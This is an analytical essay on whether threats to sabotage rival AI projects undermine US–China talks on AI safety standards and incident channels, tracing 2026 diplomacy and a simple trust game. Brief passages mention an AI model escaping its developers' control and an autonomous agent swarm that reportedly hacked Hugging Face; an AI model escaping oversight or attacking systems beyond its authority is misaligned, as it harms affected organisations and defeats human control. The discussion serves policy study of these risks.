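Other scholars disagree about how dangerous the rivalry is. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, a study of how American military AI affects strategic stability, Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) argue that Washington is adding AI to its arsenal to preserve its military superiority and hegemony. They fear that this could provoke a pre-emptive nuclear strike, and they advise Beijing to build up its own AI-enabled forces while looking for common ground with the United States. In *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?*, an article on whether AI leads great powers into war, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University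 in Shanghai argues that linked supply chains, shared dangers and cross-border communities of engineers make outright confrontation unlikely.

These are all academics, and only officials can state policy or commit the Chinese government. State media would be a better guide to what the Communist Party wants the public to believe. The foreign ministry's complaint about "fearmongering" in September 2026 was official, but it was a reaction to an essay by Amodei, who neither speaks for the US government nor helped write the MAIM proposal. So there is no good evidence yet that sabotage proposals have changed minds in Beijing. They may still have done so, since a government that took the threat seriously might discuss it only in private.

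Hendrycks and Khoja are largely right on this point. Chinese scholars' suspicion of the United States has other sources, mainly American military plans, export controls and talk of a race that somebody must win. Even Americans who criticise MAIM can sound alarming in Beijing. Wildeford and Delaney observe that accepting MAIM would mean giving up the chance to use AI to make the world order "more liberal and democratic", and that the United States may not want to abandon a possible bid for dominance.

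Reassurance would be difficult even if nobody made threats. Delaney considers whether Washington could bind itself in advance never to use superintelligence to overthrow the Chinese government. One idea is to build into American AI models a rule against helping overthrow foreign governments and a duty to block any new model without that rule. Delaney doubts that the United States would restrict itself that much, and a country that had already won could probably ignore any ordinary promise.

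An official doctrine would still damage cooperation more than a proposal. Beijing can dismiss an essay by three Americans as private opinion, but a threat from the White House would come from the people whose intentions Beijing is trying to judge.

### Hidden and hardened projects

Wildeford and Delaney suggest that, instead of negotiating, a threatened United States could promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI, harden its projects, and deliberately make it difficult for China to tell how advanced they were. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without well-coordinated red lines. China could adopt the same strategy. Inspectors would then face a government that was deliberately obscuring its progress as part of its defence.

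Mazarr expects something similar. He approvingly quotes a summary of his argument that he had ChatGPT write, which lists secrecy first among the dangers that threats encourage.

The threatening state's interpretation of these precautions matters as much as the precautions themselves. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a rival's fortified data centres and refusal to negotiate as proof of belligerence that could justify stronger measures. But a government that was only frightened might take the same precautions, especially after milder sabotage had shown that its fears were justified. Jervis's spiral model describes this misreading of fear as aggression. To escape suspicion, the accused government would have to open its data centres to the country that had just attacked it.

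Concealment caused by threats should look different from ordinary security. A developer worried only about theft would guard its networks and model weights, while one that feared sabotage would also spread its chips over more sites, duplicate its power supply and perhaps stop publishing the locations of its data centres. If threats were the cause, these changes would come after the threats, and the threatened state would be warier of inspectors from the threatening country than of inspectors from elsewhere.

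Timing alone would not settle the question, because other dangers have grown in the same period. The Emirates revised their plans for a giant data centre after Iranian missiles and drones hit the Gulf, and that decision had nothing to do with theories of AI deterrence. A Chinese developer that moved its servers underground in 2026 might have done so because of that war.

The critics' own remedies would also make AI projects harder to see. Mazarr wants the United States to conceal and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure so that no rival could expect to destroy it in a first strike. He also wants the United States to learn as much as possible about AI progress in China. If both countries followed this advice, each would try to learn more about the other's projects while revealing less about its own. Mueller, who co-wrote the RAND commentary, and Frelinger also see resilience as a source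 of stability.

So the race itself explains much of the secrecy, as Hendrycks and Khoja maintain, and abandoning MAIM would not end it. But the critics are more convincing about what hardening means. Mazarr would pair it with formal commitments by both countries not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. He admits that there is too little trust for promises alone to remove the danger, but under such commitments a fortified data centre would at least not count as a provocation, as it would under MAIM. Delaney points out that people who favour MAIM might therefore want American companies to stop short of the strongest cybersecurity so that rivals can see what they are doing, which would leave weaknesses that thieves and terrorists could also exploit.

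### Negotiating under threat

The objection most directly relevant to diplomacy is about domestic politics. Wildeford and Delaney expect that if Beijing threatens American data centres and the president then offers to negotiate limits on AI, opponents will portray the offer as weakness and giving in to blackmail. This could block even a settlement that would leave the United States better off. Delaney's later review adds that militarists and China hawks might win the argument and escalate the conflict instead. Wildeford and Delaney also recognise that the opposite could happen, with public fear of war pushing Washington into a settlement it should refuse.

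Su and Jia see a similar risk in public anxiety. If people come to think of AI as they think of nuclear weapons, leaders may face heavy "audience costs", meaning the support they lose at home if they back down after taking a public stand. Su and Jia expect these costs to push foreign policy towards extremes.

Here too, some of the damage comes from the race itself rather than from threats. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, argues that racing language makes it hard for politicians to propose cooperation without appearing to concede an advantage. Xiao adds that it also makes sharing information politically sensitive and encourages officials to see even precautions as offensive moves.

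But threats make concessions harder. A government that makes a concession in a race gives up some advantage, and if it does so under threat, it also teaches its rival that threats work and can expect more of them. It may therefore refuse a safety standard that it would have adopted unprompted. Hendrycks and Khoja's appeal to the dangers of the race does not answer this objection. They do argue that deterrence can press reluctant states into agreements that benefit everyone, but a proud government would be especially unwilling to let its public see that kind of pressure.

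Much of this harm depends on publicity. If one government warned another in private, both leaders could present the resulting agreement as their own idea. MAIM requires the rival government, but not its public, to know where the red line is. An article in TIME that urges Washington to promise retaliation is therefore a poor way to prepare for negotiations, even if the same message might work when an ambassador delivers it. However, the rival may not believe a private threat, because a leader can easily back out of it.

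Delaney suggests that the United States could also save face by slowing down and saying it did so because of its own safety concerns. This might well work once, but if governments made a habit of it, outsiders would find it harder to tell when officials who cited safety meant it.

Evidence of this political damage would have to come from domestic debates, such as legislators quoting the other side's threats when opposing talks, or negotiators demanding that the other side withdraw a threat before they discussed anything else. A cancelled meeting would prove little, because the two governments also quarrel about tariffs, chips and Taiwan. Analysts' proposals have not made talks impossible so far. Xiao and colleagues record that the two presidents agreed in May 2026 to launch a government dialogue on AI, more than a year after MAIM appeared. But neither president had to answer a formal threat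 from the other, so the agreement is a weak test of how a public sabotage doctrine would affect talks.

### Safety as a pretext

One of MAIM's justifications for sabotage is that developers may lose control of an AI project. Scientists who want shared tests and early warnings describe this safety concern in much the same words. Under a sabotage doctrine, an American statement that a Chinese model was unsafe could therefore be either advice between engineers or the first step towards an attack.

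Public threats of sabotage would discourage incident reports more than any other form of cooperation. Suppose a Chinese model escaped its developers' control for a day and Beijing told Washington. The report would help American companies look for the same fault, but it would also be evidence that a Chinese project had endangered everyone, which Washington could use to justify sabotage. A cautious Chinese official would therefore keep the incident quiet, as would a cautious American official in the same position.

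Chinese scholars already worry about safety being mixed with rivalry, for reasons that have little to do with MAIM. In the Tsinghua collection, Xiao warns that AI governance could become "absorbed entirely into geopolitical confrontation". Su and Jia give the example of a US export rule, issued in January 2025 and since withdrawn, to control the spread of advanced AI. In their account, it cut China, Russia and North Korea off from all high-end chips, model weights and cloud services. They regard it as a Cold War blockade presented as a control on proliferation. They also fear that AI rules modelled on nuclear ones will remind people of how the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted countries that had not yet tested a bomb. A country that expects such rules has a reason to advance as fast as it can before they take effect.

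Some Americans have the same suspicion about China. An article from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, argues that China is behind in foundation models and the hardware to run them, so it gains by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. The article compares this with Soviet behaviour under nuclear arms control. Readers who accept this argument will see any Chinese offer to limit AI as a trick. A Chinese threat of sabotage would strengthen their case, because China would be proposing a slowdown in American AI while threatening to impose one.

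If such suspicion had taken hold in Beijing, Chinese officials would refuse a safety test from Washington but accept the same test from the United Nations. They would ask which country a limit on training favoured before asking whether it made anyone safer.

The Tsinghua authors have not reached that point. Xiao recommends that the two countries discuss how to test AI systems and communicate better about major incidents. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the same centre, lists loss of control over advanced AI among the dangers both countries face, and hopes they can come to see each other as "co-risk bearers". These scholars are not typical. Their centre has run an unofficial dialogue on AI with Brookings since 2019, so they have more reason than most to believe in such talks. But their essays do show that some well-placed people in Beijing still take talk of AI safety at face value.

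MAIM would make this suspicion harder to dispel, although Hendrycks and Khoja can fairly say that they did not cause it, since export controls and racing language had done so before anyone proposed MAIM. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao proposes separating risk management from the competition over capabilities, so that experts can discuss an accident without discussing who is ahead. MAIM joins the two. Delaney explains that American AI would threaten China because of the size of the gap between them, so a project's danger depends partly on how far it has pulled ahead of its rivals. Washington could promise never to use incident reports or test results when choosing what to sabotage, but Beijing could not check whether it was keeping the promise.

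## The case that interests outweigh doctrine, and the US–China talks of 2026

Beijing might not need to believe such a promise to cooperate. On a third view of sabotage threats, rivals work together when they face the same danger and each expects to gain more than it gives up, whatever either has threatened in public. People who hold this view pay much more attention to what governments want and do than to what analysts recommend. They would expect AI talks to survive many threats, but to stall where the two countries want incompatible things, as they do over advanced chips.

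### Cooperation without trust

An incident channel is the easiest kind of cooperation to explain in terms of interests. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University as saying that such a system "doesn't require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust". In Sun's view, the two sides only have to acknowledge that both are vulnerable. A government that warns a rival about an escaped AI agent is mainly protecting itself against retaliation, and the rival can check its own networks rather than rely on the warning.

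Such an incident happened in July 2026, when an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open AI models. According to an article from CISS, the Tsinghua centre where Sun works, the heads of leading AI laboratories in the US and China are starting to agree that safety is urgent.

Some analysts doubt that cooperation can get far on this basis. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thinks the two governments could easily set up an alert system but doubts that they will use it effectively, and he expects it to do little to slow the competition. Sun's argument is compatible with both views because it covers warnings, not limits on what a country may build.

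Some Americans defend the talks on grounds of self-interest. At an Asia Society event in July 2026, Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, described dialogue as a matter of "self-preservation" because it lets Washington see where Chinese AI is going and what has succeeded or failed (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She added that a country that shut itself out would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

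That is a good reason for Washington to talk even to a government it distrusts, but a wary Chinese official already suspects American negotiators of wanting it. Such self-interest can bring both sides to a meeting and also make them reluctant to say much.

A sabotage doctrine could also change the two countries' interests by making it riskier to report an accident. So interests can be expected to outweigh doctrine only if the doctrine leaves the downsides of cooperating roughly unchanged, and critics of MAIM deny that MAIM would do this.

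### Arms control under nuclear threat

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated for decades while each openly prepared to destroy the other. They agreed on a hotline in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and that August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first agreements to limit long-range missiles and missile defences. Less than three weeks earlier, Nixon had announced that he was mining the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Both governments kept up their nuclear threats throughout, but they made these agreements because they wanted to avoid an accidental war and contain an expensive arms race.

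American nuclear doctrine had been hostile all along without stopping the talks, but American conduct did interrupt them. In November 1983 Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on intermediate-range missiles as new American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe. Talks resumed in 1985, and in December 1987 the two countries signed a treaty that scrapped this class of missile and allowed each to inspect the other's sites.

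These cases support public threats of sabotage less than they seem to, because nuclear threats were mostly threats to retaliate. Moscow could stay safe by not attacking, but a government could be threatened with AI sabotage just for training a powerful model.

A closer parallel comes from 1969, when China was the threatened country. After fighting on the Sino-Soviet border, Soviet officials hinted that they might attack Chinese nuclear facilities. The threat probably helped persuade China to join border talks, which opened that October. But Chinese leaders feared an attack so much that many of them left the capital, and the talks settled little for years. China kept building nuclear weapons without agreeing to any limit, and it moved closer to the United States.

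### Official talks before the CNAS report

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, regards the meeting as the point when AI formally joined the two governments' agenda. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that both delegations called the discussion constructive, but that it produced no joint statement, specific project or new framework of rules. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Direct official talks on AI safety then lapsed. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from a newsletter on AI safety in China, calls the gap a two-year freeze.

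The freeze began to end when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The two governments were quarrelling about several other issues that month. According to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), the State Department had sanctioned three Chinese firms for satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces, and the Treasury had sanctioned several Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had written a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI.

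Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI anyway. China's foreign ministry announced the decision on 19 May and said that the two countries, as leading AI powers, needed to work together on governance (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, counted the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important achievements of the visit.

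Shared fear of AI may not have been the main reason for the talks. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets Xi's emphasis on stability as an attempt to extend the truce in the trade war. Beijing had economic trouble at home and hoped to prevent new tariffs and export controls. A friendly conversation about AI risks would have served that purpose whether or not Xi worried much about them.

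At a state dinner during the same visit, on 14 May, Trump invited Xi to the White House on 24 September. Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments planned to hold AI talks before Xi arrived, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Quartz (2026) added that Bessent would lead the American delegation and that the dates and agenda were still open.

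Chinese commentators were suspicious of the plan from the start. Asia Times (2026) reported that state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing its lead, and that it would tighten controls on Chinese AI regardless. The next month, an American think tank published a report that gave them something much more alarming to write about.

### The CNAS report

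On 27 August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes. Stokes works at CNAS and was a national security official under President Obama. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is imminent or already exists, and asks how it would affect the rivalry between the United States and China. He does not predict when AGI will arrive.

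A country that built AGI first would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and it might not always succeed. Stokes describes China's approach as a messy mixture in which AGI is becoming a higher priority for the government but is not the overriding goal it is in Silicon Valley. He also warns that nobody may be able to observe a clear moment when AGI emerges. Each of these points weakens the case for a pre-emptive attack, as do Mazarr's similar doubts about a single decisive moment.

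Stokes does consider sabotage, however. The country that is behind could try to damage the leader's systems "either through physical infiltration or offensive cyber operations", according to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He also notes that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions", but cautions that bombing would cross a major new threshold in US–China relations.

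Stokes's nine recommendations to American policymakers do not mention strikes. One is to run a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might intervene to block a Chinese AGI project. Another is to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. A third is to create diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China, and to put AGI on the agenda. Stokes rejects both "unmanaged competition" and "unrealistic cooperation". He considers the subject timely partly because the May summit improved the prospects for diplomacy.

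The report therefore combines ideas that people debating MAIM usually treat as opposed. Stokes wants Washington to talk to Beijing about AGI, plan how to stop Beijing from building it, and prepare to steal it. Unlike Hendrycks and his co-authors, he does not ask the government to announce a red line, but his advice was published, so Beijing could read it.

### Headlines and Chinese reactions

The proposed strikes attracted attention after Stokes spoke at an online event on 3 September. The next day, the Chinese news site Guancha (2026) reported his remarks in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* ("'Utterly reckless': US think tank proposes attacking Chinese data centres"), relying on a South China Morning Post story. According to Guancha, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should begin to work out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. He compared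 this with how earlier policymakers came to understand nuclear weapons, reasoning backwards from the science to the policy.

The story became simpler as it spread. The headline on Wilkins's article in Futurism said it was "time to consider" strikes, which is a fair description of what Stokes wrote. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, called the idea a proposal and a recommendation. The entry carries a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views. Its wording is not fair to Stokes, who listed strikes as one option in an extreme case and recommended an exercise. Neither headline mentioned that he also wanted diplomatic channels with China.

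Guancha conceded that a think-tank report is not a US government decision, but objected that writing so openly about military strikes on Chinese data centres "poisons the atmosphere" by itself. It also quoted the American arms analyst William Hartung, who called it extremely reckless to attack data centres because of what China might or might not do with them later, and warned of a war between two nuclear powers.

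On 5 September Kankan News (2026), a Shanghai outlet, published a response by Peng Jiahao, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. Peng saw the report as part of an American trend to treat AGI as a weapon and contain it like the atomic bomb. He compared AGI to the internet, as a foundation for almost all future technology, and concluded that the United States was growing impatient in its race with China. Su and Jia had similarly complained about nuclear analogies the year before.

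These two reactions are better evidence of harm than the academic writing on American strategy, because the speakers cite a specific discussion of sabotage as a sign of what America wants. They also show how easily such a discussion can reach the Chinese public. But a news site and one researcher cannot commit the Chinese government. Guancha also distinguished between a think tank and the state, which suggests that Chinese readers can tell a proposal from a doctrine.

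### From accusations to an agreement in September

On 8 September, four days after the headlines, the US government gave Beijing a more official reason to take offence. Three agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, Lim and Kok report. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The accusation concerned distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. The developer can gain some of the stronger model's abilities this way without breaking into a network or stealing model weights. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. China called the accusation "groundless".

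This would have been a much better reason for Beijing to cancel the AI talks than a think-tank report. It came from the US government, named some of China's leading AI companies, and implicated the Chinese government itself. It also bore directly on safety work, because a country that believes a rival is copying its models will be reluctant to tell that rival much about how it tests them.

The talks went ahead within two weeks. Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier responsible for economic policy, in New York on 20 September. He told reporters that the two countries now had an AI dialogue, and that the United States had proposed a system for them to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) confirmed the next day that the trade delegations had discussed AI. On 24 September China's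 commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

Meanwhile, Trump said publicly that he wanted no new restraints on AI. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it. On the morning of the summit, 24 September, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, points out that Trump's public position differed from what his Treasury secretary was negotiating. She also lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests that week.

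The summit led to an agreement to hold talks on AI, and the White House published the results in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries would hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, meet again by November, and create a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only AI far better than humans. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written earlier that day, says the presidents had finished without an AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the summit.

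The Chinese government's list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), matches the White House's account in substance. Under its seventh item, the two countries establish a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange in November 2026, and agree to set up the incident channel. The list calls the technology artificial intelligence, whereas the White House said both countries had agreed to call it super intelligence. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

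Both governments had now made the same two commitments in writing, which is more than the Geneva meeting achieved. The commitments were modest, with no shared standard, no limit on any AI project and no inspections. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report.

### November and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent described a fuller agenda in a New York speech on 10 November, which the Treasury published. He said the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected Trump and Xi to advance it when they met in Shenzhen the following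 week.

Testing before release is the beginning of a shared safety standard, so this was potentially a larger step than the channel. But it was an American expectation, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the September agreement did not list these subjects. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for the next round or said who would staff the channel. The article also cites Christopher LaRoche, who had written in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists about Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. LaRoche warned that without shared criteria for reporting an incident or a common understanding of how to respond, one country could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

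Other disputes continued around the talks. China had proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, which its ministries said were partly meant to reduce the risk of AI escaping control. Sedensky (2026) reported in *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* that a fragile trade truce was due to expire in January. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

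Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes. He said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement would extend the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons to all major military operations.

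The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The article mentions no agreement about military use, so the claim that one exists depends on Bessent's account. On 28 November, Udinmwen wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither country had explained how the arrangement would work.

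Neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese account mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue in Shenzhen. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the two governments may count the presidents' conversation as the November exchange. The only public result from November is an understanding about human control. Neither government has announced a shared test for AI models or said that the incident channel is working.

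### What the three views predicted

If threats of sabotage make agreements possible, a frightened government should accept limits on its most dangerous projects or allow inspections of them. The two governments agreed to neither in September or November. Bessent's worry about a "misunderstanding" resembles the fear of escalation behind MAIM, but a government can fear that an accident will look like an attack even if nobody has threatened sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja could fairly answer that neither government had issued a threat, so deterrence had not had a chance to produce an agreement. That answer is hard to reconcile with the claim that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers. If the unspoken danger of sabotage were restraining Washington, Trump would have had more reason to want guardrails.

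Critics who expect public threats to damage cooperation were right about the immediate reaction. Chinese commentators seized on the CNAS report as evidence of American intentions. But there was no public sign of the damage to cooperation that critics fear. Chinese negotiators came to New York on schedule and, about three weeks after the headlines, agreed to an incident channel, the kind of cooperation that a sabotage doctrine should discourage most.

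But a channel may exist and still be useless. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Harm from sabotage threats would most likely appear in the same way, when an official in Beijing or Washington had something to report and decided to keep quiet, and no summit document would record it. The 2026 agreements are thin, but that is poor evidence of such harm, because the Geneva talks had produced even less before anyone proposed MAIM.

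The idea that interests matter more than threats fits the events best. The talks went ahead roughly on schedule despite accusations against Chinese companies and talk of bombing. They made progress on warnings, which required little of either government, but none on chips, where each government wants what the other refuses to give. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, found the same pattern in November, when a warm meeting left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unsettled.

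But this explanation is also the easiest to fit to events after the fact. If the talks had collapsed, its supporters could have said that the two countries' interests had diverged. To make a prediction, they have to identify the interests beforehand, and in 2026 there were at least two candidates, fear of AI and trade. Fear of AI had grown in both countries after Anthropic released its Mythos model in April and showed what AI could do in cyberattacks. But the September dialogue took place inside the trade negotiations, under the officials who run economic policy, when Beijing wanted to avoid tariffs and Washington wanted China to buy American farm goods. Talks that depend on a shared danger should last as long as the danger does, but talks that are part of a trade bargain could end when the bargain does.

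The sequence is weak evidence against the critics for other reasons too. Stokes holds no office, and the invitation to Washington and the plan for AI talks both came before his report, so cancelling would have meant abandoning a presidential visit over a think-tank paper. The accusations about copied models came so soon after the headlines that, if Beijing had walked out, nobody could have said which had caused it. Both governments also strongly wanted a successful summit, which may have hidden harm that would have been visible in a year when relations were worse.

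The events of autumn 2026 are therefore evidence mainly against the strongest version of the critics' case, that public discussion of sabotage by itself makes talks impossible. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of an official doctrine. The 1983 walkout suggests that governments tolerate hostile language for years but react to a new deployment. A declared American policy of sabotaging Chinese AI, with forces assigned to carry it out, would be closer to a deployment than to public discussion.

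Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, a few weeks before the trade truce is due to expire. If the truce lapses and the incident channel opens anyway, fear of AI accidents will look like the stronger motive for the AI talks. If both fail, the AI talks were probably a by-product of the trade negotiations, and their survival in September probably had little to do with how either country regards threats of sabotage.

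## How much trust shared standards and incident reports need

A government deciding whether to share safety standards or report AI incidents has to guess whether its rival will do the same. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd treats trust as a belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Such trust comes in degrees, and how much a government needs depends on what it could gain or lose. A small game in Kydd's style shows where the three views of sabotage threats differ.

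### A trust game with invented numbers

Suppose Beijing and Washington can each cooperate, for instance by reporting serious AI incidents, or refuse. The invented numbers below give the value of each outcome to Beijing.

| | Washington cooperates | Washington refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Beijing refuses | 2 | 1 |

Beijing does best if both countries cooperate, so it has no reason to cheat if Washington cooperates. But it would rather refuse than be the only one reporting. Suppose the outcome is worth 3 to Beijing if both cooperate, 2 if only Washington does, 1 if neither does, and 0 if only Beijing does. If p is the chance that Washington cooperates, cooperating is worth 3p to Beijing and refusing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Cooperating is therefore better when p is above 1/2. Beijing needs to think Washington only slightly more likely than not to cooperate,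 which is much less than most people mean by trust.

Threats of sabotage could change these payoffs in two ways. Critics of MAIM worry that a report would help an attacker, so Beijing's payoff if it alone reported would be −3 instead of 0. Supporters expect sabotage to punish a government that refuses to cooperate while its rival cooperates, which would lower that government's payoff from 2 to 0. People who think interests matter more than threats would focus on the payoff from mutual cooperation, which might rise from 3 to 5 if AI accidents became more dangerous.

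| Change to Beijing's payoffs | Value of cooperating | Value of refusing | Cooperation pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3p | 1 + p | 1/2 |
| A report helps an attacker (0 becomes −3) | 6p − 3 | 1 + p | 0.8 |
| Sabotage punishes refusal (2 becomes 0) | 3p | 1 − p | 1/4 |
| Both of these | 6p − 3 | 1 − p | 4/7, about 0.57 |
| The shared danger grows (3 becomes 5) | 5p | 1 + p | 1/4 |

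With these numbers, a larger shared danger lowers the threshold by the same amount as a threat of sabotage does, without giving Beijing a new reason to think Washington is hostile.

A threat might well lower p itself by giving Beijing reason to think Washington is hostile. Suppose that peaceful governments cooperate, hostile ones refuse, and Beijing starts with p at 0.6. Of 100 governments that look like Washington, 60 would then be peaceful and 40 hostile. If 40 per cent of the peaceful ones and 80 per cent of the hostile ones would publicly threaten sabotage, 24 peaceful and 32 hostile governments would make threats. Only 24 of those 56 are peaceful, so a threat lowers p to about 0.43. If both kinds of government threatened equally often, Beijing would learn nothing from a threat, and p would stay at 0.6.

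Under the first assumption, the absence of a threat is informative too. Of the 44 governments that make no threat, 36 are peaceful, which raises p to about 0.82. That is just high enough for Beijing to cooperate even when a report could help an attacker.

With trust at 0.43, Beijing would still cooperate if the threat only punished refusal. It would not if its reports could also help an attacker, because cooperation would then require trust of 0.57. At 0.6 it would cooperate in both cases, though only narrowly in the second. The dispute between MAIM's supporters and critics therefore depends heavily on how strongly a threat signals hostility and how much a report reveals. The supporters have a fair case on hostility, since frightened governments may also make threats, but the critics have the stronger case on what reports reveal.

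Real diplomacy is harder than the game, because a peaceful government may also refuse out of fear, and each side's doubts then increase the other's. The game also leaves out whether anyone can see a refusal. Washington knows if Beijing stays out of a standards agreement, but it usually can't tell an unreported accident from no accident, so it can't punish Beijing for keeping quiet. For incident reports, a threat of sabotage therefore has most of its drawbacks but adds little pressure to cooperate, and the trust needed is closer to 0.8 than to 0.57. A threat might even push a government into signing a reporting agreement and then discourage it from reporting anything.

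### Why standards need the least trust

A government that adopts a safety standard on its own often loses little. Checking whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon protects Chinese cities whether or not American companies run the same check. If adopting the standard alone is worth 1 to Beijing, the same as joint refusal, cooperating is the better choice at any p above zero. The loss can be larger when a standard delays a valuable model. A developer that waits three months while its rival does not may lose customers, and a government that expects a short lead to be decisive would consider the delay a serious loss.

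The two countries already write some AI standards together through the AI committee run by ISO and the IEC, two of the main international standards bodies. An American institute provides the committee's secretariat, and the committee first met in Beijing in 2018. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage the risks of its AI. Companies adopt it voluntarily, and it contains no test of whether a model can break into a power grid.

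In November 2024 the United States, eight other countries and the European Union launched a network of AI safety institutes to develop common ways of testing models. China was not among the founders, but it and the United States each have their own checks. Since 2023, China has required companies to assess and register many public generative AI services. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* describes an American system of pre-release review that is only "nominally" voluntary. A shared standard would therefore mostly mean aligning existing checks.

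Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, proposes a joint technical group that would meet regularly to discuss how to evaluate models, what to expect of testing before release and how to classify risks. Such a group could discuss methods long before it discussed results, because a method for measuring hacking ability reveals little about any particular model. Sharing a model's score would show a rival how far a project has progressed, which is useful information for a saboteur.

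Sharing test methods carries some risk too. A developer who knows the exact questions can train a model to pass, and detailed questions about pathogens can themselves be dangerous. The two governments could agree on what a test must cover and then each write their own questions.

A public sabotage doctrine would add little to the downsides of sharing methods, but it could do more harm to the shared standard. If failing a shared test marked a project as dangerous and so exposed it to sabotage, the pass mark would become a red line. Negotiators would then argue over whose projects the pass mark put at risk, and engineers' views of what was safe would count for much less.

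### An accident that looked like an attack

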